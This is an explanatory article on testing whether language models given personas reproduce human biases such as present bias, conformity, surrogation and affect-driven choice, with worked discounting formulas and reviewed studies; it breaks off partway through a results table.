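# Human cognitive biases in language models: testing time discounting, surrogation, conformity and affect-driven choice

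## The four biases, and three claims about a model that shows them

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement in which people depart from a standard of good reasoning in a predictable direction. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the notion in 1972. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and their answers often show similar errors. Some researchers now describe an imagined person to the model, including an age, an income and sometimes a childhood in poverty or a past addiction. They ask the model to answer as that person and check whether its choices show the biases that psychologists have documented in people with that background.

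Such a test can target almost any bias. Four biases make a useful set because each departs from a different standard. They are overvaluing the present, treating a measure as the goal, following a majority and deciding by feeling.

### Four biases in people

Time discounting is people's tendency to prefer a smaller reward that comes sooner to a larger one that comes later. The literature review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the strength of this preference is associated with people's health and socio-economic position. A discount rate measures how fast a reward loses value as the wait for it grows. Present bias is a narrower tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. Someone with present bias takes €50 today over €60 in a month, yet prefers €60 in seven months to €50 in six, although the extra wait is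 one month both times. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, an experiment in rural China, used these same delays and found that about half of the participants in Yunnan province whose answers were orderly enough to score reversed their choices about money in this way.

Surrogation means treating a measure of a goal as the goal itself. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction starts working to raise the satisfaction survey score instead. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term, found that managers tend to pick the option that maximises the measure even when that option works against the strategy the measure is meant to serve.

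Conformity means shifting one's answer towards a group's. For example, a member of a hiring panel thinks the second candidate is the strongest, but names the first after hearing four colleagues do so. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, many people misjudged the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer.

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks, benefits or options by the good or bad feelings they evoke. For example, a buyer might decide that a house's roof is probably sound because they love the house. Kahneman described one group of Americans who would pay more for travel insurance covering death in a terrorist attack than another group would pay for insurance covering death from any cause, including terrorism.

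### What makes a choice biased

None of these behaviours is a mistake in itself. Someone whose rent is due tomorrow has a good reason to take €50 today rather than a larger sum later. A choice is biased only relative to a standard, which the tester has to state.

The standard for present bias is consistency over time. Someone who would want €10 to wait an extra month half a year from now should also want €10 to wait a month from today. A person can discount the future heavily and still be consistent, so two groups may differ in their discount rates without either showing present bias. The standard for surrogation is the person's own goal. For conformity, it is the correct answer or, if there is none, the answer the person gave before hearing the group. For the affect heuristic, it is the information about risk and benefit, so the judgement should not change if only the feeling does.

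Psychologists have argued over such standards for decades. Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of the research on biases, holds that many biases are rules of thumb that serve people well in the situations they face. Copying others is an obvious example, since they may know something. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, make a similar concession about social proof, the assumption that a thing is good because other people endorse it. They acknowledge that people may have reasons for their preference that nobody has mentioned.

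The difficulty is worse with an imagined person. If the description mentions debts, a preference for early money may reflect the bias or a sensible response to the debts. A single choice cannot separate these explanations, but a pair can if the two choices differ only in something the standard treats as irrelevant, such as whether both rewards are delayed by six months.

### Models, prompts and personas

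Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Can you come", which is much more likely to be followed by "home" than by "bananas". If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes the more likely of the two. The software draws one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

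The prompt is the text that the user supplies. A persona is a description of a person that the tester puts in the prompt, with a request to answer as that person. It may be as short as "You are a socialist" or include dozens of attributes. Some are demographic traits, such as age, sex, income, education or country. Others are life-experience traits, or things that have happened to the person. Like "eat" in the example above, a persona is added text that shifts the probabilities of what follows.

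The software draws tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and testers repeat each question many times and count the results. If 70 out of 100 runs choose the earlier reward, the model's rate for that prompt is 70%, but the runs do not stand in for 100 different people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas, each built from the attributes of one real respondent to the European Social Survey, and asked each persona every question three times. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that remains among real people after accounting for their attributes. Repeating a question therefore gives a steadier estimate of the model's answer for that profile, but reproduces very little of the variety found among people.

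A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On the €50 and €60 question, it might work out that the extra wait is the same in both pairs and then answer consistently, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

### Why researchers simulate respondents

The practice began as a way to get survey answers cheaply. Argyle and colleagues took thousands of participants in large American surveys and turned each one's background into a short first-person text ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"). They then had OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 continue each text, and called the result a silicon sample. For the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, GPT-3's votes correlated with those of the matching participants at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among political independents in 2020, the correlation was 0.02. One of their studies, in which the model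 listed words to describe supporters of the two parties, cost $29. They proposed that social scientists use such samples to try out question wordings and plan analyses before paying human participants.

The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed a similar idea in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They called it *Homo silicus*, a companion to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Researchers give the model money, information and preferences, put it in a situation, and see what it chooses. The first draft used GPT-3, and the authors have since rerun the work on newer models. In one experiment, GPT-4 judged whether a hardware store acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. The researchers varied the price rise and gave the model one of six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, collecting 100 answers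 for each combination. The left-leaning personas always called the original rise, from $15 to $20, unfair, while the conservative and libertarian personas were more tolerant. In about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical, which would be unlikely in a human sample of that size. Horton and colleagues treat such runs as pilot studies whose results still need to be confirmed with human subjects.

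Market researchers want simulated consumers for much the same reasons, speed and cost, and companies now sell them. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, warn that a simulated panel can match a survey's overall result but reverse the pattern within subgroups, and buyers often need to know the subgroup pattern.

Accurate simulated people would also let a developer see how a chatbot treats an impatient or easily swayed user before real people use it. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examined whether a simulated person could predict a real individual's biased choices from demographic information and a record of earlier dialogue. The results were mixed, but better with the dialogue than with demographics alone.

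The accuracy of silicon samples depends heavily on the set-up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined a study by Argyle and colleagues that had compared the pattern of associations among survey answers in GPT-3 and in people. The correlation between the human and silicon patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the configuration. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from a newer model, GPT 5.4, still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

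### Three claims

Horton and colleagues use the model as a tool for learning about people. Other researchers study the model for its own sake. Both may report that "the model shows the bias", and the sentence can mean three different things:

- The model itself has the bias: with no persona in the prompt, its answers depart from the standard.
- The persona reproduces the human group difference: adding a trait changes the strength of the bias as much as that trait does among people.
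- The model amplifies the bias or the group difference: one or the other is larger in the model than in comparable people.

An invented example shows how one claim can be true while another is false. Suppose the human baseline is that 60% of people who grew up poor take the smaller, earlier reward, compared with 40% of everyone else. Two models then answer the same question, each with and without a poor childhood in the persona.

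| | With the trait | Without the trait | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Model B | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

Model A reproduces the group difference but not the level, meaning the overall strength of the tendency. It would be useful to a researcher asking whether childhood poverty matters, but would badly mislead one estimating how many people will take the early money. Model B amplifies the group difference. It matches people exactly when the trait is absent, so the whole excess appears when the prompt mentions poverty, as it would if the model were applying a stereotype. A third model with rates of 80% and 60% would amplify the level and leave the difference unchanged. Whether a model counts as reproducing or amplifying the difference also depends on the scale. Model A's rate triples, from 10% to 30%, while the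 human rate rises by half, so Model A amplifies the difference when it is measured as a ratio. A tester therefore has to choose the scale before looking at the results.

The evidence that models themselves have biases is broad. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. The eight biases they tested included anchoring and framing, but none of the four described above. A model that shows a bias under one prompt may not show it under another. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), conformity was absent when the prompt did not reveal which experiment was running, and a single sentence describing a disagreeable person removed it in all three model families tested.

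Suchecki and Florès provide the best evidence on group differences, though it concerns attitudes to matters such as immigration and climate change. They compared 14,000 personas with the people behind them. As a share of the total spread in human answers, the spread explained by the persona's attributes is about 19% among people, 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers follow the profile far more closely than people's answers do, which is a reason to expect exaggerated group differences in tests of bias too. But the exaggeration is uneven, and some differences between personas shrink. GPT-5-mini, for example, answered "Quite interested" in politics for 88.6% of the personas, which leaves little room for groups to differ.

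The strongest claim of amplification comes from the commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), which argues that models exaggerate human biases and that many of these biases grow from one generation of models to the next. Much of the research it cites concerns prejudice about race, gender and other social categories, but it also draws on work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found amplified biases in moral decisions. These findings concern the level of a bias, so they do not settle whether personas with and without a hard childhood differ more than the corresponding people do.

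### The same answer by another route

All three claims are about a model's answers, and a model may give a biased answer without reaching it as people do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested for this by having 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. A sentence before the question presented the purchase either as a treat or as a practical errand. According to the theory being tested, a person in the mood for a treat attends more to quality and less to price, and so buys the premium version more often. Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat sentence, on average more than twice as often. In ten of the models, the researchers then varied price and quality slightly to measure how strongly each affected the choice. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence showed both expected changes, less weight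 on price and more on quality. The models' choices therefore shifted as people's do, but usually without the full change in weighting that the theory uses to explain the shift in people. This comparison depends on the theory being right about people, as the researchers acknowledge.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same objection to Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human behaviour well, but general-purpose models did almost as well with fairly simple prompting, and accurate predictions do not show that a model shares a mechanism with people.

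Yechiam and Tarabeih found that a model can reach a biased answer without any sound inference about what other people want. They told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who likes more money would do that, so the choice isn't evidence of which currency people prefer. Both models still leaned towards the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly as when the prompt described a genuine preference. In its written answers, GPT-4o treated the choice as a sign of preference every time. Someone who only counted answers would mistake this for following the crowd, even though the crowd had expressed no preference between the currencies.

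## Writing a person's background into the prompt

In a test of whether a poor childhood changes a model's choices, each decision about how to describe the person in the prompt can affect the result. The prompt can address the model as the person, describe the person from outside or present an interview. It can state a trait outright, hint at it through a name or include it in a life story. It can be one line or several pages long, and the person can be invented or copied from a survey record.

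### Role wording and ways to convey a trait

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 earlier papers and found that their persona prompts differed mainly in how they worded the role and how they conveyed the trait. Some researchers wrote "You are a Hispanic woman", others wrote "Think of a Hispanic woman", and others showed a short interview in which the interviewee had already stated her gender and ethnicity, leaving the model to continue in her place. They conveyed the trait in ordinary words, in the style of a survey form ("a person of gender 'female'"), or through a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested all nine pairings of role wording and trait description on five open models, with personas from 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity.

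In one task, each model described itself as the persona 100 times per prompt. Lutz and colleagues then counted the words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas. "Resilience" was typical for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-white groups. There is little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish real people's self-descriptions, so a long list of such words suggests stereotyping. The interview format and the surnames produced the fewest such words in all five models. When the prompt began with a plain description, "Think of a Hispanic woman" or "Think of a Hispanic man", OLMo-2-32B wrote nearly 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompt was in English. It never did so with the interview format.

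Wording mattered less when models had to pick an answer from a list, which is closer to what a test of bias requires. For eight of the groups, the researchers compared the models' answers to 100 opinion questions with those of real Americans. In the best-performing model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from the human answers was about 0.14 with "You are" or "Think of" and 0.12 with the interview when it stated the trait openly. Random answers would have scored 0.25. Using surnames did not bring the answers closer to the human ones. Two of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than random answers. Llama usually put almost all of its probability on a single option, whereas members of real groups rarely agree that much.

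The interview format is therefore a reasonable default, though its advantage on closed questions is small. Surnames are of little use for describing life experience, since no surname conveys a poor childhood or a past addiction. They can also mislead models, some of which treated surnames common among Black Americans as those of people living in France.

### Invented people and matched respondents

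The easiest way to get hundreds of personas is to have a model invent them. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) generated 400 this way in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. One is Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert, practises calligraphy and day-trades shares. Because Hassan is invented, the model's choices can't be compared with those of a real Hassan. His description also reveals much about the risk preference being studied, because a day trader presumably tolerates risk.

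A persona built from a survey record avoids the first problem. The largest study of this kind, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, re-ran the Global Preference Survey with models in place of people. The original survey measured patience, risk-taking, trust, altruism and two forms of reciprocity in nationally representative samples. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* reports that, among the people surveyed, these preferences vary with age, gender and cognitive ability, and differ more between individuals than between countries.

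The virtual survey covered about 70,000 respondents in 74 countries and eight models, counting GPT-4o-mini twice because it ran once in local languages and once in English. Each persona was a line or two giving one respondent's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability, but nothing about income or past experience. To measure patience, the researchers asked whether the persona would take a sum today or a larger sum in 12 months, adjusting the amounts over five questions. They also asked for a rating, from 0 to 10, of the persona's willingness to give up something today to benefit more later.

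The personas matched individual people only weakly. Averaged over the models, personas' patience correlated positively with that of the matching people in 97% of countries, but a one-point rise in the model's patience score went with a rise of only 0.07 points in the person's own score. That link disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, gender and ability, so the models' scores added almost nothing to what those three attributes already predict about a person's patience.

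The models did better on group differences, agreeing with the human data on 77% of comparisons by age, gender and ability across all six preferences, and on every comparison for patience. However, among people of the same age, country and self-rated maths skill, women were slightly less patient than men, and only three of the eight models reproduced this. The other five made women more patient. The models probably matched the simple comparison between men and women because the women's personas differed from the men's in other ways, such as the maths rating. The models also exaggerated the effect of that rating. The coefficient linking maths skill to patience was 0.03 in people and between 0.17 and 0.29 in the models.

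The models reproduced differences between countries poorly. In the human data, people in richer countries were more patient, with a correlation of 0.63 between average patience and income per head. In the models, the same correlation ranged from -0.29 to 0.29. When the researchers randomly split each country's personas into two halves, the halves gave nearly identical averages, so the errors were systematic rather than noise. GPT-4o did best, reproducing 13 of 35 published country-level findings. GPT-4o-mini reproduced seven in English but one in local languages, so the persona's language should also be reported. The fit was also better for richer countries, so testers have the least reason to trust personas who grew up in poor countries.

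### Flattened groups and richer records

Critics of simulated respondents say that a model reduces a group to its stereotype and gives all its members much the same answer. The evidence supports them when the persona is a short list of demographic traits. Suchecki and Florès found that the attributes in their personas determined the models' answers far more than the same attributes determine people's. When they left out the three most influential attributes, the variation explained by the personas fell by about half.

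One remedy is to include more information about the real person in the prompt. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, tested this using data from 5,461 people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a long survey on health, ageing and retirement. They built two simulated respondents, or agents, for each person and had both predict a survey answer that had been held back. One agent received seven demographic traits, while the other also received the person's remaining survey answers, about 175 in all.

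The researchers scored the agents by comparing the overall distribution of their answers with that of the real people. The score is roughly the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Over 15 questions, it averaged 0.42 for the demographic agents and 0.28 for the agents with survey answers. One question bears directly on time discounting because it asks which period matters most to the person when planning saving and spending. On that question, the score improved from about 0.43 to 0.28.

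The flattening is clearest in a question about the chance of still working full-time after 63. Real respondents clustered at the two ends, because many were nearly sure that they would or would not. The demographic agents gathered in the middle, while the better-informed agents came closer to the two clusters. The demographic agents were also too good at compound interest. Nearly all of them worked out correctly that €2,000 at 10% grows to €2,420 in two years, but many real respondents got it wrong. Giving the agents survey answers narrowed this gap but did not close it. A persona that calculates too well may also choose too consistently, which matters for any test of bias.

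Richer records therefore answer part of the criticism. But the experiment used only one fairly small model, Qwen 3 14B, because privacy rules kept the data off commercial services. The researchers withheld only the target question, so the prompt could still include answers to closely related ones. A conventional statistical model trained on other respondents also predicted individuals' answers better than the language model did on 11 of the 15 questions. Suchecki and Florès warn that extra detail may make a persona's answers more predictable without restoring the variation found among real people who share the same attributes. This is compatible with the experiment's findings, because giving every persona a different record spreads answers out across the sample even if each persona remains more predictable than the person it is based on. A tester interested in childhood poverty would therefore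 do better to add it to several hundred different records than to repeat one "poor" persona several hundred times.

### Adding an experience

Most of these prompts describe what a person is like but include little about what has happened to them. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied life events directly. It used 100 personas, which combined two genders, five world regions and ten personality descriptions, and gave them to 11 models. Playing each persona, a model filled in a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, read about an event in the persona's life, wrote a reflection on it and filled in the questionnaire again. The 11 events included unemployment, divorce, chronic illness and retirement. The persona's gender, region and starting personality stayed fixed between the two questionnaires.

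The events changed the answers more than repeating the questionnaire did, but the changes often didn't match those seen in people. Long-term studies of people associate each event with changes in certain traits, such as a rise in neuroticism after the onset of chronic illness. The models' ratings moved about as often on traits with no documented change as on traits with one. Where the human evidence gave a direction, the models' ratings moved the same way in 48% to 70% of cases, while guessing would give about half. Retirement produced the wrong change in every model. People tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but most personas became more conscientious. Only 11% to 16% of the shifts were of a size typical of people.

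Demographic traits made almost no difference to how personas responded to an event. Wang and colleagues divided the personas into ten groups by gender and region and compared each group's typical change. On a five-point scale the groups usually differed by about 0.04 points, and no gender difference remained significant after statistical correction. Suchecki and Florès found strong demographic effects, but they measured the level of an answer, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how far an event shifts it. A model can give consistently different answers for men and women and still shift those answers by the same amount after a job loss. The changes also varied too little between individual personas, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, compared with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 that the researchers took from human studies.

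The 11 events did not include childhood poverty or addiction, and all were recent, whereas the persona's childhood was decades ago. The main results are also self-ratings made after the event, so they don't measure what the persona would choose.

### From self-description to choice

Wang and colleagues tested choices in a follow-up with eight models, using ten everyday decisions related to the same personality traits. Changes in self-ratings hardly predicted changes in decisions. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.105, and only three were clearly above zero. An event could make a persona rate itself as more anxious or less organised without changing its decisions much.

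The same gap appears with demographic personas. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models personas that differed in gender, age, politics or education. They measured the models' values with a standard questionnaire and with real requests for advice or information, for which they recorded the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies expressing different values. They then compared the shift each persona caused with the difference between the corresponding groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the questionnaire shifts scored 0.60 on the long version and 0.47 on the short one, while the shifts in reply probabilities scored -0.03. The questionnaire shifts were also 3 to 3.5 times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread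 of each profile.

One reason may be that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. A model can easily tell that "has a forgiving nature" concerns agreeableness, and can then answer as an agreeable person should. When Song and colleagues reworded personality items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. The reply measure is also limited because it scores fixed texts rather than what a model would write freely.

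The risk study by Liu and colleagues shows the same fading within a single experiment. They gave two small models the 400 invented personas and three tasks, each less directly about whether the person likes risk. In the first, the model labelled the persona as risk-loving, neutral or risk-averse. In the second, it divided $10 between shares and government bonds. In the third, it chose between gambles and guaranteed sums, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how heavily a loss weighs against an equal gain, with 1 meaning that they weigh the same.

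| Task | Llama 3 8B, men | Llama 3 8B, women | OLMo 2 7B, men | OLMo 2 7B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Put into shares, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Weight of a loss | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

A gap of 70 points or more in the label shrank to about a dollar in the investment and to no significant difference in the gambles. Age differences shrank in the same way. The gambles may simply have been too hard for small models, and stronger ones could behave differently. Even so, a stereotyped label is poor evidence that the persona's choices will follow the stereotype. Asking a persona whether it is impatient shows only what the model associates with the description, so a tester who wants to know whether it acts impatiently needs to have it choose between rewards.

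### Traits that nobody mentioned

A persona always leaves things out, and the model's answer may depend on how it fills the gaps. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed how this can spoil an experiment. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper looking at one of 40 groceries, and varied only the price. Then they had the model complete sentences about things the prompt had not mentioned. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing brand, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the current price.

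Those guesses would be sensible outside the laboratory, because a high price usually means an expensive shop, but in an experiment they make the comparison invalid. People in a survey of about 1,000 Americans, which used the same products and prices, bought less as the price rose. The model's simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, as though a very low price were a bad sign.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The product costs $6; do you buy it?" can mean "What do shoppers do when they happen to find it at $6?" or "What would this shopper do if someone set the price at $6 and changed nothing else?" In the notation of causal inference, the answer to the first is P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase Y given an observed price D, and the answer to the second is P(Y | do(D)), the probability when the experimenter sets the price. Because these answers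 differ, no model can give both correctly from the same prompt, however capable it is.

Their experiment varied a price, but the same argument applies to personas. A model told that someone grew up poor may also assume low savings, less schooling, worse health or a dangerous neighbourhood. Any of these could produce a preference for receiving money sooner.

Stating the missing facts helps up to a point. Adding demographic traits brought the simulated purchases closer to the human ones. In a further test, Gui and Toubia started from 14 demographic traits and added psychological measures step by step, including the person's discount rate and present bias, until the prompt held 30 variables. The error fell at first and then rose. They suggest that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they fixed the price of the brand competing with Coca-Cola, for example, the simulated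 shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its rival. Real shoppers are seldom so strict about price. The result is compatible with the gain that Garzón and colleagues obtained from 175 survey answers, because they compared only a very short record with a very long one. Since extra facts can increase the error, a tester should check whether each one helps.

Gui and Toubia instead prefer to tell the model how the experiment works, including that the price was drawn at random. This reduced the error in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. In tests of bias, however, the explanation may help the model recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its result. A prompt could explain which fact varies between personas without naming the bias under test.

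### One childhood, four prompts

Suppose the tester wants to know whether childhood poverty makes a persona more likely to take €50 today over €60 in a month. Three of the four prompts describe a 42-year-old woman in Dublin who finished secondary school and earns €38,000 a year, and they differ by one sentence. The fourth contains only the question. The percentages are invented.

| Prompt | Added sentence | Takes the €50 |
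|---|---|---|
| No persona | None, and no base description | 10% |
| Irrelevant history | "When you were a child, your family's front door was green." | 18% |
| Poverty | "When you were a child, your family often could not pay for food or heating." | 40% |
| Outcome named | "You are impatient and hate waiting for money." | 97% |

The poverty sentence accounts for 22 of the 30 percentage points between the poverty persona and the bare question. The other 8 appear when the model plays any persona, even a woman whose only recorded memory is a green door. A tester who compared the poverty persona only with the bare question would therefore overstate the effect of the poverty sentence. The control sentence should be about as long as the poverty sentence and sit in the same place, and the tester should repeat the comparison with several wordings and base descriptions, in case the result depends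 on one phrase.

The 97% measures obedience, since the prompt named the answer, but it is still useful as a check on the question. If even an openly impatient persona waited for the €60, the question could not detect impatience, and a null result for poverty would mean little. Mixing the two kinds of sentence is risky. The second half of "You grew up poor and never learned to save" gives the model the answer, even though the whole sentence reads like a life history.

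A personality label is more direct than a personal history but less direct than naming the outcome, and its effects are hard to predict. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) asked older models to decide on college applicants and measured anchoring, meaning how far the decision on one student influenced the decision on the next. GPT-4o scored 0.112 with no personality and 0.338 when the prompt made it agreeable. A neurotic personality barely changed GPT-4o's score, at 0.097, but raised Llama 3 8B's from 0.059 to 0.840. If a tester adds "anxious" to the poverty persona for realism, the result may therefore reflect that word rather than the poverty.

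The tester also needs to find out what the model assumes about the woman beyond what the prompt states. In separate runs, the prompt can ask the model to complete sentences about her savings, debts and health. Suppose the model gives the poverty persona €500 in savings and the green-door persona €9,000. Taking the €50 may then be a sensible response to having little money. In this example, the tester states the same savings in both prompts, runs the choice again, and finds that the difference drops from 22 points to 9.

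Which figure to use depends on the human study it is compared with. Adults who grew up poor often have less saved, so a study that simply compares them with everyone else includes the effect of those savings. The 22-point figure is the counterpart of that study, provided the savings the model assumed are realistic. If the human researchers adjusted for present wealth, the counterpart is the 9-point figure.

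## Testing time discounting and present bias

A persona that takes €50 today over €60 in a month may have present bias or may be impatient about any delay, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. Economists and psychologists describe the difference with discounting formulas, which give the value today of a later reward.

### Three discounting formulas

In exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value in every period of waiting:

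V = A / (1 + r)^D

Under exponential discounting, an amount A that arrives after D periods is worth V = A/(1 + r)^D today, where r is the discount rate per period. At a rate of 10% a year, $110 in a year and $121 in two years are both worth $100 today. Each extra year of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, whether it begins now or in ten years. Someone who discounts exponentially therefore never reverses a choice between two rewards just because both are delayed by the same additional time.

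Psychologists usually fit a hyperbolic formula to people's choices:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here the discount rate is k, normally per day. Value falls fast over the first days and more slowly after that. To find k, a tester looks for two rewards that a person finds equally attractive. Suppose they are $31 today and $85 in 7 days. Then 31 = 85 / (1 + 7k), so 1 + 7k = 85/31 = 2.74, and k = 1.74/7, or about 0.25. Anyone with a lower k waits for the $85, and anyone with a higher k takes the $31. A k of 0.25 is extreme because it makes $100 in 30 days worth less than $12 today.

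Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a one-off penalty to any reward that does not come at once:

V = A, if the reward comes now
V = β × A / (1 + r)^D, if it comes later

The present-bias factor β lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the formula becomes exponential. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, describe the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic formulas as more realistic than the exponential one for people whose preferences are inconsistent over time. The inconsistency is easy to see with a β of 0.7 and no other discounting, so that r is zero:

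| Choice | Value of the $100 | Value of the $120 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $120 in a month | 100 | 84 | $100 |
| $100 in 12 months or $120 in 13 months | 70 | 84 | $120 |

The extra wait is one month in both rows, but the penalty doesn't apply to the $100 in the first row because that money is available now.

A hyperbolic discounter can also reverse a choice, but gradually. With a k of 0.01, the discounter prefers $100 now to $120 in 30 days, and continues to prefer the $100 until both rewards are delayed by about 50 more days. With a β of 0.7, the choice reverses as soon as neither reward is immediate. Testers should therefore try several added delays, including short ones, to see which formula fits better.

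### Telling impatience from present bias

A very impatient person can still be consistent over time. Someone who discounts exponentially at 25% a month values $120 in a month at $96 today, so they take $100 now, just as the person with present bias does. When both rewards are moved a year away, they still prefer the $100, because both rewards lose the same proportion of their value.

A questionnaire in which the smaller reward always comes today cannot distinguish present bias from impatience at a constant rate. Varying the delay to the larger reward gives weak evidence, because present bias makes the implied discount rate appear highest over short delays. But hyperbolic discounting has the same effect, and so does a small fixed inconvenience of waiting, such as having to remember that someone owes you money. A better test offers the same two rewards twice, the second time with an equal delay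 added to both.

The tester then compares how often the model takes the smaller reward in each version. In the invented results below, two different effects of a poor childhood look identical if the tester asks only about money today.

| | Takes $100 now over $120 in a month | Takes $100 in 12 months over $120 in 13 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trait | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| With the trait, result A | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
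| With the trait, result B | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

In result A the trait makes the persona more impatient without changing its present bias, while in result B it affects only present bias. The amounts should keep the rates well away from 0% and 100%, since a persona that always takes the $100 can't show a difference. The prompt should also specify that both payments arrive automatically and with certainty. Otherwise the nuisance of collecting a later payment counts against only the $120 in the first pair but against both rewards in the second, which produces a reversal without any present bias.

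### The heroin patient

The standard discounting questionnaire, named after the psychologist Kris Kirby, has 27 items, each offering a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. To score it, the researcher tries a range of values of k and keeps the one that predicts the most answers. Kirby and colleagues found a k of about 0.025 in people dependent on heroin and 0.013 in people who did not use drugs.

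In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave the questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and had them answer as two personas. One was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The other was a 36-year-old with a high-school education who had used heroin regularly for about eight years and was receiving counselling and medication as an outpatient. The researchers took the second persona's details from Kirby's patients, all of whom were in treatment. In the main version, the model answered each item with one word, "now" or "later".

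| | k, comparison | k, heroin | Ratio | Value today of $100 due in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 | $72 and $57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 | $93 and $89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 | $95 and $93 |

The ratio between the two groups' discount rates is close to the human one, but the difference in money is much smaller. A history of heroin use lowers the value of the delayed $100 by about $15 among people, but by only $4 in Qwen3-4B and about $2 in Qwen3-8B. Both models discount too little, since even their heroin personas are more patient than Kirby's comparison group. A Gemini model and a Claude model also had discount rates of 0.0016.

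The result is weaker evidence about addiction than it looks, because the two personas differ in employment, finances and education as well as in drug use. There was also no control persona with a different long medical history. The software always chose the most probable token, so each condition is a single run with no measure of chance variation. The score can take only certain values, and changing a few of the 27 answers can move it from one value to the next.

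### Searching for the switching point

Each answer on the questionnaire shows only that k lies above or below some value. A model that waits for $85 rather than take $31 might have a k of 0.2 on that item, or 0.002. So Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the exact amount at which the model's choice switched. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which the switch must lie. The search went no higher than 20 times the immediate sum. They ran it on all 27 items, once with one-word answers and once with the model reasoning briefly before it answered.

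The table gives the median k at the switching point, with the number of items that had one in brackets.

| | Ordinary adult | Heroin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one word | 0.018 (26) | 0.033 (24) |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 0.037 (10) | 0.117 (3) |
| Qwen3-8B, one word | 0.057 (8) | 0.002 (9) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 0.046 (12) | 0.012 (13) |

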